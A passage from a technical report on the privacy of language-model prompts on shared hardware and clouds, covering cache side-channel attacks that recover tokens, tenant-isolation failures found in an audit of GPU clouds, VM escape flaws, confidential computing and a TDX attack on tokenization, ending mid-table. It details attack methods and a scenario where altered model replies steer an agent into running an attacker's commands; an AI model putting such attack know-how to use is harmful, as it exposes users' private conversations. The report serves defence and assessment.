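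These figures are too favourable for two reasons. First, the judge was lenient, and accepted a recovered text that had "Cyanobacteria and fungi" in place of fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. Second, most of the tests matched recorded cache measurements to existing texts. In a live attack on OpenClaw, a popular agent, Weiss and colleagues recovered the meaning of a reply's first 32 tokens in 30% of cases, compared with 62% in the corresponding test with recorded measurements. A newer Intel processor also reduced the success rate, to 38% for Phi-3-mini and 32% for Llama 3.

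### When the GPU and the processor share a cache

Doing the embedding lookup on the GPU does not hide it on an Apple M1, because this chip's processor and GPU share a cache. Xu, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SLAC*, used Prime+Probe from an ordinary program on the processor to observe lookups on the GPU. The size of the cache and of each embedding determines how much the attacker can learn:

4,096 sets × 16 lines × 128 bytes = 8 MB of shared cache

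4,096 sets ÷ 32 sets per embedding = 128 groups of sets

The second line is for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The attacker identified the right group for at least 99% of its tokens. With only the 3,000 most common tokens as candidates, each group contained about 23 tokens. The attacker then used its own copy of the model to choose the most likely token in each group. This recovered 71% to 79% of the tokens in TinyLlama's replies and 79% to 89% for GPT-2 Medium, an older and smaller model. The higher figure in each range is for an attacker who could also run programs on the GPU, which filled the cache faster and more cleanly.

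For prompts, the attacker only had to identify the one disease or stock symbol in each prompt, choosing from a list of 1,000 diseases or 100 stock symbols. The attacker succeeded in 76% to 81% of cases with information from the processor alone, and in 91% to 95% with information from the GPU as well. The attack did not recover the rest of the prompt.

The attack may also be much harder to carry out on a model in normal use. Xu and colleagues measured the cache immediately before and after each lookup. In normal use, the rest of the model then reads far more than 8 MB of weights for each token, which would soon overwrite the traces. A real attacker would therefore have very little time to check the cache, which takes about 5 milliseconds. Xu and colleagues expect the attack to work on the M1 Pro, M1 Max and M2 after some adjustment, but the M3 manages GPU memory differently.

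| Attack | Hardware and models | Where the lookup runs | What attacker and victim share | Recovered from replies | Recovered from prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Intel Core i9-13900K, NVIDIA RTX 3060; five models with about 3 to 10 billion parameters | Processor | Processor, model file | Text 94.8% similar to the original | Text 82.7% similar, mostly from short prompts |
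| Adiletta and Sunar | Intel Comet Lake processor, NVIDIA RTX 2070 Super; Llama models | Disputed | Processor, model file | Up to 40% of English tokens; 80% to 90% of an API key | Not tested |
| Weiss and colleagues | Intel laptop and desktop processors; Phi-3-mini and Llama 3 | Processor | Core, library code, model server | Meaning of 57% to 93% of replies; 30% of openings on a live agent | Nothing |
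| Xu and colleagues | Apple M1; TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium | GPU | Cache, model | 71% to 89% of tokens | One keyword from a known list, in 76% to 95% of cases |

### Shared files and merged memory in a cloud

In all four studies, the attacker and the victim were ordinary programs under one operating system. Containers also share an operating system, so if they share the model file too, Flush+Reload should work between tenants much as it did between programs. Operators have good reason to share the file, because keeping one copy for all containers saves many gigabytes.

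Giving each tenant a private copy of the model prevents this attack. When Gao and colleagues made llama.cpp copy the model into its own memory, loading took 17% longer, and running two or more copies of the program used about 32% more memory. They would rather let only approved programs share the model file, but software for running models locally does not yet offer that control.

VMs normally have separate memory, but a hypervisor can merge pages with identical contents to save space. Two tenants who download the same open model have many identical pages, so merging could expose the embedding table again. An operator can turn merging off, though each machine then fits fewer VMs. Adiletta and Sunar say turning it off would make public clouds significantly safer, but they do not recommend it in general because it reduces performance.

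An attacker who shares no memory pages with the victim can still use Prime+Probe. Operators can block this attack in the L1 cache by giving each tenant its own cores, which leaves some capacity idle, or by turning off hyper-threading, which Weiss and colleagues say can reduce performance by 25% to 35%.

Neither measure protects the last-level cache, which all the cores of a processor share. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024) concluded that attacks through this cache are feasible in modern public clouds, but none of the four attacks on language models used it on a server. Weiss and colleagues tried it for detokenization but found that the cache had too many sets to check in the time available. Gao and colleagues expect similar difficulties with the embedding table, because many tokens share each set and the attacker does not know where the victim's table is in memory.

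Some Intel server processors can divide the last-level cache between programs, which leaves each program with less cache. Gao and colleagues say this stops both Prime+Probe and Flush+Reload. It probably does not fully stop Flush+Reload, because the feature limits where a program can store new data in the cache, but the program can still read shared data from any part. The feature also does not divide the L1 cache.

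### What changes on a large serving engine

Engines built for data centres, such as vLLM, usually keep the embedding table on the GPU and look up the rows there. A separate graphics card has its own caches, which a program on the processor cannot probe. Attacks on the embedding table are therefore mainly a danger on personal computers and on small servers that run llama.cpp or similar software. Their operators could move the table to the GPU too, but it takes up scarce memory. For Llama 3 8B, it needs:

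128,000 tokens × 4,096 values × 2 bytes = about 1 GB

Someone might still find a way to observe the lookups through the GPU's own caches, although MIG divides the main one between tenants.

Detokenization stays on the processor even in a large engine, so the attack by Weiss and colleagues is more relevant to data centres. But the attacker would have to run code on the same core as the engine, share its library code, and send prompts to that same running copy of the engine. An ordinary API user normally cannot run code on the engine's machine, and a tenant in a neighbouring container may have no access to the engine.

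The published attacks also reconstruct one reply at a time, so their success rates don't apply to a busy server that generates dozens of replies at once. An attacker would see tokens from all of them without knowing which belonged together. A rare token could still reveal, for example, that somebody had mentioned a certain disease.

The most thorough defence is to make every lookup access the same memory, whatever the token. This would also help against a malicious host that tracks the memory accesses of an encrypted VM. The simplest way is to read the whole table each time and keep only the row that the model needs. For TinyLlama, each token would then require:

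32,000 rows × 4,096 bytes = 131 MB, instead of 4 KB

This would add less overhead for detokenization, because the text table is much smaller. A developer could also replace the embedding table with a small network that calculates each row, but this takes more computation and requires changing the model. Adiletta and Sunar suggest adding random reads to hide the real ones, though they have not measured how much this would slow the model. Shuffling the text table or restarting the server from time to time is easier, but an attacker who can still send prompts needs only about six minutes to learn the new patterns.

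## What cloud providers promise and what tests have found

Many attacks on conversations depend on details that a customer cannot see, such as whether a neighbour uses the same processor core or whether the hypervisor merges identical memory pages. The customer has to rely on the provider's assurances, which are of three kinds. A contract term gives the customer a legal claim if the provider breaks it, but it does not stop anyone from reading data. A description of the architecture explains why a leak should be impossible, but the customer has to trust that the real machines match it. Evidence that a customer can check, such as a software version or the result of an outside test, requires less trust but usually covers only part of the system.

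### AWS's assurances for rented machines

Amazon's cloud, AWS, offers all three kinds for EC2, its service for renting VMs. They rely on the Nitro System, which combines special cards, a security chip and a small hypervisor.

The AWS service terms, as quoted in Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*, state that AWS's own personnel "do not have access to Your Content" on Nitro machines and have no technical means of getting it.

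According to AWS, nobody can log in to a Nitro host or read the memory of a customer's VM. AWS says that staff who maintain the servers can use only a limited set of logged administrative commands, none of which gives access to customer data. Slides from AWS (2026) make the same claim about AI accelerators, and AWSInsider (2024) reports that the claim covers model weights and the data that models process, which would include prompts.

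AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* says that two customers' VMs never share an L1 or L2 cache or run threads on the same core. AWS also says that VMs never share memory pages. These restrictions should prevent a tenant in one VM from using Flush+Reload on a model file in another, and from watching detokenization through the L1 cache. The claims do not cover the last-level cache or the memory controller, both of which researchers have used for timing attacks. A customer who wants to rule out those attacks needs a host with no other tenants.

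The outside evidence covers only some of the claims. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the Nitro System and, AWS reports, found "no gaps" in its design that would undermine AWS's security claims. But NCC Group examined only the administrative interface and what employees could do with it, and left out the Nitro hypervisor and firmware. The review therefore supports the claim about AWS's staff, but NCC Group did not test whether a hostile customer could break out of a VM. On EC2, AWS also offers attestation, a signed report of what a machine is running, so customers can check some things themselves.

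### Where one company's responsibility ends

AWS's promises apply to the machine it rents out. The customer has root on that machine and decides who else may use it. AWS and Google Cloud both document time-slicing as a feature customers turn on in their own Kubernetes clusters. A company that turns it on has to keep its own users apart on the GPU. Microsoft Azure rents out some VMs with only a share of a GPU, and for those Microsoft has to make sure nothing leaks from one customer's turn to the next.

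Vercel, a web hosting company, has a service called Sandbox that runs untrusted code, including code that AI agents write. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) explains that Vercel rents whole physical servers from AWS and runs each customer's code on them in a "microVM", a very small VM. AWS keeps its other customers off these servers, but Vercel is responsible for keeping its own customers apart on each one.

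Vercel does this with Firecracker, an open-source program that AWS wrote for its own Lambda and Fargate services. In its design paper, AWS lists covert channels among the risks that Firecracker should protect customers' programs against. Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023) found that Firecracker itself adds no defences against side channels in the processor and relies entirely on the Linux kernels of the host and the guest. AWS recommends settings for the host, but other companies that run Firecracker have to apply them themselves. Their customers cannot assume that AWS's claims about EC2 also hold between microVMs.

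Companies that mainly rent out GPUs for AI, often called neoclouds, differ widely in how they separate tenants. One of them, CoreWeave, originally gave each tenant a namespace on a shared Kubernetes cluster. It later built its own Kubernetes service because that separation was not enough, according to vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026). The leading AI laboratories rent whole physical machines and generally give the cloud's staff only read-only access, according to *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026).

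Providers also differ in how much they encourage outsiders to look for flaws. AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle all publish rules for researchers who report security problems, and Azure and Google pay more than $100,000 for the most serious ones. Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays for such reports. The others offer at most a contact address. Rewards make it more likely that outsiders have looked for flaws, but they don't guarantee that a cloud is secure.

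### Hosted model services

Someone who sends prompts to a hosted model does not rent a machine and can inspect very little. The company that runs the model decides what to log and whether users share an engine and a prompt cache. If that company rents its machines from AWS, the contract term about access binds AWS's staff but not the company's.

The user therefore needs separate answers about the engine and the machines underneath it, because isolating the machines well does not make up for poor separation in the engine. Gu, Li and colleagues found prompt caches shared between organizations. That sharing and the leak on Cloudflare Workers AI were both problems in the engine, and neither required a break-in.

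Even a well-separated engine can run on badly separated machines. Nanos and colleagues say that a growing number of neoclouds sell access to models running on the same infrastructure they rent out by the hour. Other model providers rent GPUs from a neocloud, sometimes through a reseller. The user may never learn which company owns the machine or whether strangers can run programs on it.

### What each way of separating tenants keeps out

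The table compares five ways to run a model. It assumes correct settings and up-to-date software.

| Option | Attackers it keeps out | Attackers who remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared engine on its own machine | Tenants who run their own programs | Other users of the engine; the operator | Lowest; slower replies if each user has a separate cache |
| Own engine in an ordinary container | Other companies' API users | Neighbours who share the GPU, the processor or the operating system kernel; the operator | Memory for another copy of the model |
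| Own engine in a sandboxed container | The same, and most attacks through the host's operating system kernel | Neighbours who exploit side channels, the GPU driver or the sandbox; the operator | Some speed with gVisor; memory for another kernel with Kata |
| VM with its own GPU | The same, and current neighbours on the GPU | Neighbours who exploit the hypervisor, the last-level cache or the memory controller; the operator | A whole GPU, even when idle |
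| Dedicated host | All current neighbours on the machine | Earlier tenants who left something behind; attackers on the network; the operator | A whole server, even when idle |

Copy Fail, a Linux flaw from 2026, shows why an operator might choose a sandboxed container. E2B, a company that runs code for AI agents, explains that the flaw let an ordinary program alter the operating system kernel's copy of a file in memory. All the containers on a host share these copies, so an attacker in one container could change a program that the others use. Tenants in separate VMs each have their own copies. E2B sells microVMs, so it has an interest in the comparison, but its reasoning follows from how containers work.

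A separate kernel can add little memory use or startup time. In the design paper *Firecracker*, AWS reports that each microVM adds less than 5 MB of memory and starts an application in less than 125 milliseconds. The added memory is negligible next to the 16 GB of weights in a small language model. Kata Containers has mostly used QEMU, a more flexible program whose more than 1.4 million lines of code give an attacker more places to look for bugs.

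gVisor does not replace the host's GPU driver, so code in a container may still be able to exploit flaws in that driver. A VM with its own GPU avoids this by running its own copy of the driver.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five of the products on six measures, including how much of the host an attacker can reach, what information leaks and how quickly developers release fixes. It concluded that no single measure was enough to judge between the products.

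### An audit of 25 GPU clouds

Nanos and colleagues work with SemiAnalysis, a research firm that publishes ratings of neoclouds. From April to July 2026, they tested 32 clusters at 25 providers in depth. They looked for known flaws and wrong settings, and disclosed no new flaws. They used several language models and public descriptions of the flaws to develop their tests.

One test used a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit that NVIDIA had fixed in July 2025. At several providers, the testers could still use it to break out of their container and gain root on the machine underneath. That machine was a VM, which limited the damage, and the testers did not try to break out of it. They also list escapes from VMs among their findings, but describe no example.

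### Shared Kubernetes nodes

The most serious case involved vCluster, a program that gives each tenant a separate Kubernetes control plane, the part of Kubernetes that decides what runs where. Tenants' containers can still run on the same machines ("shared nodes"), or each tenant can have its own ("private nodes"). One provider chose shared nodes for customers who had no reason to trust each other.

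The testers could see the names of other tenants' namespaces and details of the physical machines. They then found three further mistakes:

- All the software on the cluster was more than two years out of date.
- The network rules that should have blocked traffic between tenants did not work properly.
- The kubelet, the program that manages containers on each machine, was reachable from the public internet.

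Together, these mistakes gave the testers three possible routes into other tenants' systems. They built a working attack for one route in an afternoon and used it to run their own code in a second tenant account that the provider had set up for them.

Another tenant on the cluster was a well-known company that served open models to the public, both directly and through OpenRouter, a service that forwards prompts to many model providers. Nanos and colleagues say that any tenant could have exposed the personal information of the company's users with a trivial attack. An attacker could also have changed the models' replies, and an agent that runs commands without asking its user might then have carried out the attacker's instructions.

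Their summary says they read data across tenants, "including on inference endpoints" that served the public. The detailed write-up shows an attack only on their own second account and does not say whether they saw anyone's prompts. The attack is good evidence that an attacker could have reached the conversations, but not that anyone read one.

vCluster confirmed the main facts and said that the provider had ignored its documentation, which calls for private nodes in such cases. A separate control plane keeps one tenant from managing another's containers through Kubernetes, but it does nothing to stop a container escape on a machine that both tenants use. The company also sells products for setting up private nodes, so its advice serves its own business, though the reasoning is sound. The provider fixed the problems after several months of reminders.

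### One key to every tenant's metrics

Another provider gave each tenant a page of charts in Grafana, a program for displaying measurements. At first, the testers' page also showed another tenant's machine. After the provider corrected the page, the testers found that the key it used still gave access to every tenant's logs and metrics. The provider had separated the tenants on the screen but not in Prometheus, the database that supplied the charts. The tenants included banks, telecommunications companies and a national intelligence agency.

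The testers list project names, GPU activity and statistics from vLLM, including the number of requests and the time to first token, but no prompts or replies. The logs of a badly configured engine might contain conversation text, and even the statistics could help an eavesdropper. On a quiet server, the time to first token of a single request could indicate the length of its prompt, and the attacker would not need to share a machine with the victim.

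### Errors in the network partitions

Clusters of GPU servers often use InfiniBand, a fast network that separates tenants with partition keys. Two machines can communicate only if they belong to the same partition. One provider created a new partition for the testers but left the default one active. The testers stopped after a simple query returned 532 names of machines and connections, some of which identified other customers.

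At a second provider, the testers' machines belonged to both their own partition and the default one, which contained every machine on the network. The testers could find 80 machines but could not get their own four to communicate properly. The provider said it had not finished setting up the cluster because it had rushed the delivery. The provider also had one key that gave root access to every machine in the cluster. AWS says no such access exists on its Nitro hosts.

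Seeing a machine's name is much less serious than reading its traffic. But when prefill and decode run on different machines, the KV cache also crosses the network, so an isolation failure may put whole conversations at risk.

### Old data in the network card

Renting a whole server does not prevent every leak from one tenant to the next. Many GPU servers contain an NVIDIA BlueField card, a small computer with its own processor, memory and operating system. Providers use it to run the firewall and to keep tenants' networks apart. In the card's default mode, anyone with root on the server can also control the card, and on a dedicated server the tenant usually has root.

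Nanos and colleagues point out that reinstalling the server's software does not erase the card, so a tenant who altered the card could affect the next tenant. The testers found at least one machine where a tenant could reach the card, but they did not demonstrate an attack that survived a change of tenant. To prevent such an attack, the provider can turn on the card's "zero-trust" mode and reinstall the card's software between customers.

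### How far to trust the audit

Nanos and colleagues do not name the providers where they reached other tenants' data or say how many of the 25 had each problem, so a customer cannot use the article to choose a safe provider or estimate how common these failures are. They do name Azure for running an NVIDIA driver older than their recommended minimum, although Azure passed their other version checks. An old driver is a risk, but they did not show that this one exposed anyone's data.

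SemiAnalysis has a reason to make its findings sound dramatic, because it sells research on this industry and the article promotes its next set of ratings and its free testing tool. But vCluster's account supports the most serious case, even though it embarrassed vCluster. SemiAnalysis also says that every provider either confirmed a fix or let the testers verify one. Providers, in turn, have reasons to play such findings down. One provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or rephrase an earlier finding about visible machines.

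The audit found ordinary mistakes, most of which an unskilled attacker could have exploited. These mistakes are probably a more immediate danger to customers of small GPU clouds than the timing attacks researchers have demonstrated in laboratories.

### PwnEscape and the limits of virtual machines

A VM limited the damage when the auditors escaped from containers, but VMs have flaws too. In August 2026, Vercel offered $1 million in prizes to anyone who could break out of its sandboxes. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found a way to read the host's memory from inside a microVM. Yibelo writes in *PwnEscape* that the search took three days and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis.

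The flaw was in the host's networking code, not in the hypervisor. Network packets carry a checksum, a short code that helps detect damage. Linux sometimes postpones calculating it and records where in the packet to write the result. A VM can influence that location for the packets it sends. The host checked a packet's header and later wrote the checksum over part of it, so it then used information it had not checked.

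Each packet could carry about 32 bytes of the host's memory back to the attacker. Hardly any packets would be needed for the text of a long conversation:

8,192 tokens × 4 characters ÷ 32 bytes = 1,024 packets

Finding the conversation would take far longer, because searching one gibibyte of memory at this rate requires over 33 million packets. The Hacker News reports that Vercel confirmed the leak on its live service, but that no one in the challenge showed they had read a customer's files, secrets or application data. Sandbox runs code, not language models, so an attacker would be more likely to find an agent's files than its full conversation.

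Yibelo also crashed hosts and gained root access on one, but only on test machines. Yibelo's follow-up, *Firecracker VM Escape*, describes taking control of a host from a Firecracker microVM. Red Hat and the Linux kernel's security team rate the flaw critical, according to AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026). Linux's developers have released a fix, though the programmer who wrote it calls it only one layer of defence. There is no sign that anyone has used the flaw in a real attack.

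A month later, another flaw exposed much more memory at once. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers at Terra Security read about 127 GB of a server's memory from a VM they had rented from DigitalOcean. The flaw was in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. KVM uses a table to restrict each VM to its own memory. After a certain kind of reset, the processor kept using a page of this table that KVM had already released. The VM could then fill that page with entries pointing anywhere in the host's memory.

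On a shared GPU server, that memory could include prompts another customer's engine was processing. The flaw affected only AMD-based hosts that allowed nested virtualization, which lets customers run VMs inside their own VMs. DigitalOcean fixed its servers without any action from customers, and no one has reported a real attack.

Two more flaws from 2026 depended on nested virtualization. One affected servers with ARM processors, according to The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026). The other, Januscape, could let an attacker take over every VM on a host, according to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*. Ubuntu notes that customers are not at risk from Januscape if their provider does not allow nested virtualization. Providers whose customers do not need the feature can therefore remove this group of risks by turning it off.

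VMs still protect much better than containers alone. Breaking out of VMs took previously unknown flaws, while the auditors escaped from containers through a flaw that NVIDIA had fixed about a year earlier. But the breach at NHN Cloud also reached a hypervisor, and a provider that relies on VMs has to be able to update its hosts within days.

### Questions to ask a provider

The questions below draw partly on a checklist that vCluster wrote for operators. A customer who rents a machine can answer some of them by testing it. Someone who only uses a hosted model has to get most answers from the company that runs it, including answers about that company's suppliers.

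| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Does anyone else run programs on the machine or GPU that handles my prompts? | A contract term that guarantees a dedicated GPU or host, and a description of how the provider enforces it |
| If tenants share machines, what separates them? | A named method, such as a VM for each tenant, and a recent outside test that tried to break it |
| Do other users share my engine's prompt cache? | Documentation of separate caches or a secret salt for each user, and a timing test with two accounts |
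| Who can read prompts in memory or in logs? | A contract term that covers every company involved, an outside review that states what it left out, and attestation where available |
| How old are the GPU driver, the Container Toolkit and the host's kernel? | Version numbers on a rented machine; otherwise, dated records of updates |
| Can other customers on my host use nested virtualization? | A written answer, and the date when the provider fixed the 2026 flaws |
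| Can one tenant reach another's machines or metrics? | A test from a second account, including direct requests to the monitoring database |
| What does the provider erase between tenants? | A procedure that covers GPU memory, disks and the software on network cards |

A timing test can be cheap, as Gu, Li and colleagues showed in their audit of prompt caches. Tests of the network or the container software need the provider's permission. The safest method is to ask for a second tenant account and try to reach that one, so that a successful attack exposes only the tester's own data. The auditors did this at the provider with shared nodes. Such a test gives the provider's customers better evidence than a certificate that does not say what the assessors examined.

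## Confidential computing for inference

A provider with good answers to all these questions can still read prompts in the memory of its own machines. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor and the GPU protect a customer's data while processing it and produce signed evidence of the software they are running.

### What changes for each attacker

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) are processor features designed to keep root on the host from reading a VM's memory. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues) explains how TDX does this. Each encrypted VM has its own temporary key, which stays in the processor's memory controller. If the host tries to read the VM's memory, it gets a fixed pattern instead of the encrypted data. If the host overwrites that memory, the processor detects the change when the VM next uses it. The hypervisor still decides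 when the VM runs and which memory it gets, but it has to go through the TDX Module, a protected program signed by Intel.

A privileged container on the host has no more power than the host itself, so it should lose access to the prompts too. Someone who escapes from a container or breaks into the hypervisor, as the attackers did at NHN Cloud, should also lose access. But a privileged container inside the encrypted VM could still read the prompts, because the VM's own root can read everything there.

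| Attacker | With an ordinary VM | With an encrypted VM and a confidential GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Root on the host, including through a privileged container | Reads prompts in memory | Cannot read memory directly, but can watch how the VM uses it |
| Someone who can open the server | Reads prompts in memory | Can attack the memory hardware and forge evidence |
| Tenant in another VM | Uses timing signals; reads prompts after escaping its VM | Uses timing signals; has the host's limited view after escaping |
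| Root inside the VM | Reads everything in the VM | The same |
| Another user of the same engine | Tests guesses against the prompt cache; benefits from engine bugs | The same |
| Company that chooses the serving software | Reads whatever the software logs | The same, unless users can check the software first |

### One request from start to finish

NVIDIA publishes a reference design for Kubernetes that runs each group of containers in its own small encrypted VM. A request to a language model on such a machine goes through these steps:

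1. The host starts the VM and gives it a GPU. The processor computes a hash of the VM's starting software, called a measurement.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode. Its driver runs inside the VM, where the host cannot alter it, and the driver and the GPU agree on keys for encrypting the data they exchange.
3. The VM obtains two signed reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU. A verification service compares them with the expected values. If they match, a key service sends the VM the key that decrypts the model.
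4. The user's device checks the reports too. The processor's report includes a fingerprint of the VM's public key, so the device can encrypt the prompt in a way that only this VM can undo.
5. The engine decrypts the prompt inside the VM, cuts it into tokens and sends them to the GPU, which runs prefill and decode.
6. The new tokens return to the VM over the encrypted connection. The engine turns them into text, encrypts the text and sends it to the user.

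The rest of the protection achieves little unless the user's encrypted connection ends inside the VM, rather than at the provider's gateway as in an ordinary service.

Data crosses PCIe through a "bounce buffer", a region of memory that the host can see but that holds only encrypted data. It is less clear whether data in the GPU's own memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe it as encrypted, but NVIDIA's release notes (2025) mention encryption between a GPU and its memory chips only for the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory is outside the GPU package. On data-centre cards with HBM, the protection probably comes mainly from hardware that blocks outside access. That would stop the host's software as well as encryption would, but it may protect less against a physical attack on the chips.

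Comparing measurements with expected values is the step that depends most on people. A measurement is a hash, and it is useful to an outsider only if someone has published the software that produces it. Because the measurement only identifies the software, an engine that saves every prompt to disk can still pass attestation if its hash is on the list of expected values.

Few users will compare hashes themselves, so an app has to do it for them. If the same company writes the app, runs the server and compiles the list of approved hashes, users gain little unless outsiders can inspect all three. As a safeguard for the operator's own software, NVIDIA's driver accepts no work until someone marks the GPU as ready, which should happen only after attestation. A GPU in developer mode is already marked as ready, but it fails attestation.

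### How much speed it takes

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same server with and without confidential computing. The server had eight NVIDIA Blackwell B200 GPUs and an Intel processor with TDX. Their company presumably has an interest in showing low overhead, but the comparison was well controlled.

| Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Single GPU, patched software | Under 1% |
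| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters, on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | 2.8% and 3.6% in two tests |
| Single GPU, SGLang as shipped, launching GPU kernels one by one | About 35% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | About 10% to 13% |

The wide range comes from the cost of giving the GPU instructions. Launching one GPU kernel took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because the command has to cross an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that launched about 181 kernels for each decode step. A step took 2.6 milliseconds without protection and 6.4 with it. The extra launch time explains only part of that gap:

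181 launches × 12.25 µs = about 2.2 ms of the 3.7 ms added

With the whole step recorded in advance as a CUDA graph, which the GPU can run after a single command, the protected version took 2.59 milliseconds and the unprotected one took 2.50. An operator can therefore avoid most of the slowdown by using CUDA graphs.

When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them slows inference further, and a CUDA graph cannot remove this delay. Using fewer GPUs reduces it. Four B200s ran MiniMax-M2.7 at 94% of the speed of eight, so the extra four mostly added encrypted traffic.

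Asad and Grunseid attribute the losses of 30% to 40% to avoidable configurations, but they count short replies to long prompts as one of these, and someone who wants a private summary of a long contract can't avoid that. The fixed setup also needs about 700 MB of GPU memory, which is small on a card with 183 GB. Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation, VM startup, or systems that send the KV cache between machines.

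For the older Hopper generation, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites a study by Zhu and colleagues that identified transfers between the processor and the GPU as an important source of overhead. They put the overhead on an H100 below 7% for most typical queries and close to zero for large models and long texts.

Those transfers matter most when a server often swaps one model for another. Martinez Ibarra and colleagues, whom the H100 benchmark also cites, found that swapping took longer in confidential mode. On the B200, the encrypted connection carried about 10 GB per second, because only one processor core at a time handles the encryption for each GPU. At that rate, loading a small model's 16 GB of weights takes about 1.6 seconds.

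Hopper also protects less when a model needs several GPUs. In the mode that gives eight GPUs to one VM, NVIDIA does not encrypt the traffic between the GPUs. Blackwell has hardware to encrypt that traffic. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user confirms that an encrypted VM with eight B200s works with a newer driver.

### Whether several tenants can share a confidential GPU

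Confidential computing would be much cheaper for small tenants if each could rent a single MIG instance and keep its data hidden from the host. Gu and colleagues reported that NVIDIA's white paper lists confidential computing with MIG as an official configuration, but that NVIDIA had not released the driver for it.

As of mid-2026, NVIDIA still did not support MIG in confidential computing (CC) mode. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, which describes the first general release of the Kubernetes design in May 2026, states that "MIG and vGPU are not supported in CC mode." NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 1.1.0 list a newer GPU platform among the new features, but not MIG.

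NVIDIA's marketing has caused some confusion about whether MIG works with confidential computing. One product page advertises up to seven MIG instances on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, "securely isolating each instance with confidential computing". In the forum thread *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a customer who tried to turn on both features got an error message, and a reply confirmed that the combination was unsupported. A customer in *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU* noticed that a newer white paper no longer seemed to include several tenants per GPU as a use case, and nobody in that thread had got it to work.

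Each encrypted VM needs at least one whole GPU, and MPS did not work in confidential mode in the August 2025 release. These limits rule out the published attacks between tenants on one GPU. The event timers used in TIMESLICE-SANDWICH are also unreliable in confidential mode, which Asad and Grunseid say is a deliberate measure against timing attacks.

Two tenants' encrypted VMs can still share a server, each with its own GPU. Encryption does not change how long a request waits for a shared memory controller, so timing attacks between separate GPUs might still work. An operator has to put every GPU on the server into confidential mode, and NVIDIA requires a paid licence for production use.

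### Services built on these protections

Large technology companies have used these ideas in different ways. The difference that matters to someone outside the company is which parts of the system they can check.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Its servers used Apple's own chips at launch, so it relied on neither TDX nor NVIDIA's confidential mode. According to Apple, the servers delete a user's data after replying, and staff cannot log in to them remotely. The user's device encrypts a request only to servers whose software appears in a public log, which Apple can add to but not secretly rewrite. Apple also publishes the software images and provides a virtual environment for running them, so researchers can examine the software that servers report running. They still have to trust Apple's hardware to report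 it accurately.

Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. It uses encrypted VMs and GPUs in confidential mode. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides users' IP addresses from Meta. In Meta's design, the app checks each server's measurement against a log kept by a third party. Outsiders can compare that log with the software images that Meta makes available to researchers, an arrangement similar to Apple's.

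Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips behind encrypted connections and attestation. At launch, outsiders had Google's technical description and a review by NCC Group, which found a timing leak, considered low risk by Google, in the relay that hides users' addresses. An outside review is useful evidence, but it covers the system at one moment, unlike a public log, which covers each new version of the software.

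Microsoft Azure rents out encrypted VMs with NVIDIA H100s, and Hornetz and colleagues note that customers can use them through its machine learning service. The customer installs the software and can verify the attestation reports from the processor and the GPU, which gives the customer more control than a finished service does. But people who use the customer's chatbot don't get this evidence unless the customer passes on the reports and publishes the software it runs.

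### Reading prompts from an encrypted VM

Hornetz and colleagues showed that a malicious host can recover prompts from a VM protected by TDX without decrypting its memory. The host observes the inference engine as it turns text into tokens. This step normally runs on the CPU, so a confidential GPU doesn't hide it.

An engine such as llama.cpp looks up each piece of text in a hash map, a table divided into many short lists called buckets. In one example, the first entry in bucket 2,813 is "PAINT" and the second is "Hello". To look up "Hello", the program reads "PAINT", finds that it doesn't match, then reads "Hello" and stops. If the program's host can see which entries it reads and where it stops, the host learns the word.

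TDX lets the host temporarily block parts of a VM's memory, which is useful for jobs such as moving a running VM to another server. The attacker blocks all the pages that hold the table. When the VM tries to use one of them, it stops and the host learns which page it needs. The host unblocks that page, blocks it again after the lookup, and waits for the next one. The page alone narrows the choice considerably:

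128,256 tokens ÷ 2,175 pages = about 59 tokens per page

The host narrows it further by checking which 64-byte pieces of the page are in the processor's cache. It cannot read their contents, but its attempt to access a piece behaves differently if the VM has just used that piece. Because the host pauses the VM at the right moment, its measurements are far less noisy than those in the cache attacks by ordinary programs described earlier.

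The attacker must first find the table in memory. For Llama 3.2, this took about six hours and roughly 4,000 prompts, and the location stays valid until the engine restarts. After finding the table, the attacker needs to observe each victim's prompt only once. Another language model, GPT-5 nano, then separated the prompt from the unsuccessful lookups around it.

Hornetz and colleagues tested 500 one-sentence questions and compared each original prompt P with the recovered text P′:

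similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn P into P′) ÷ (length of the longer text)

| Result | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
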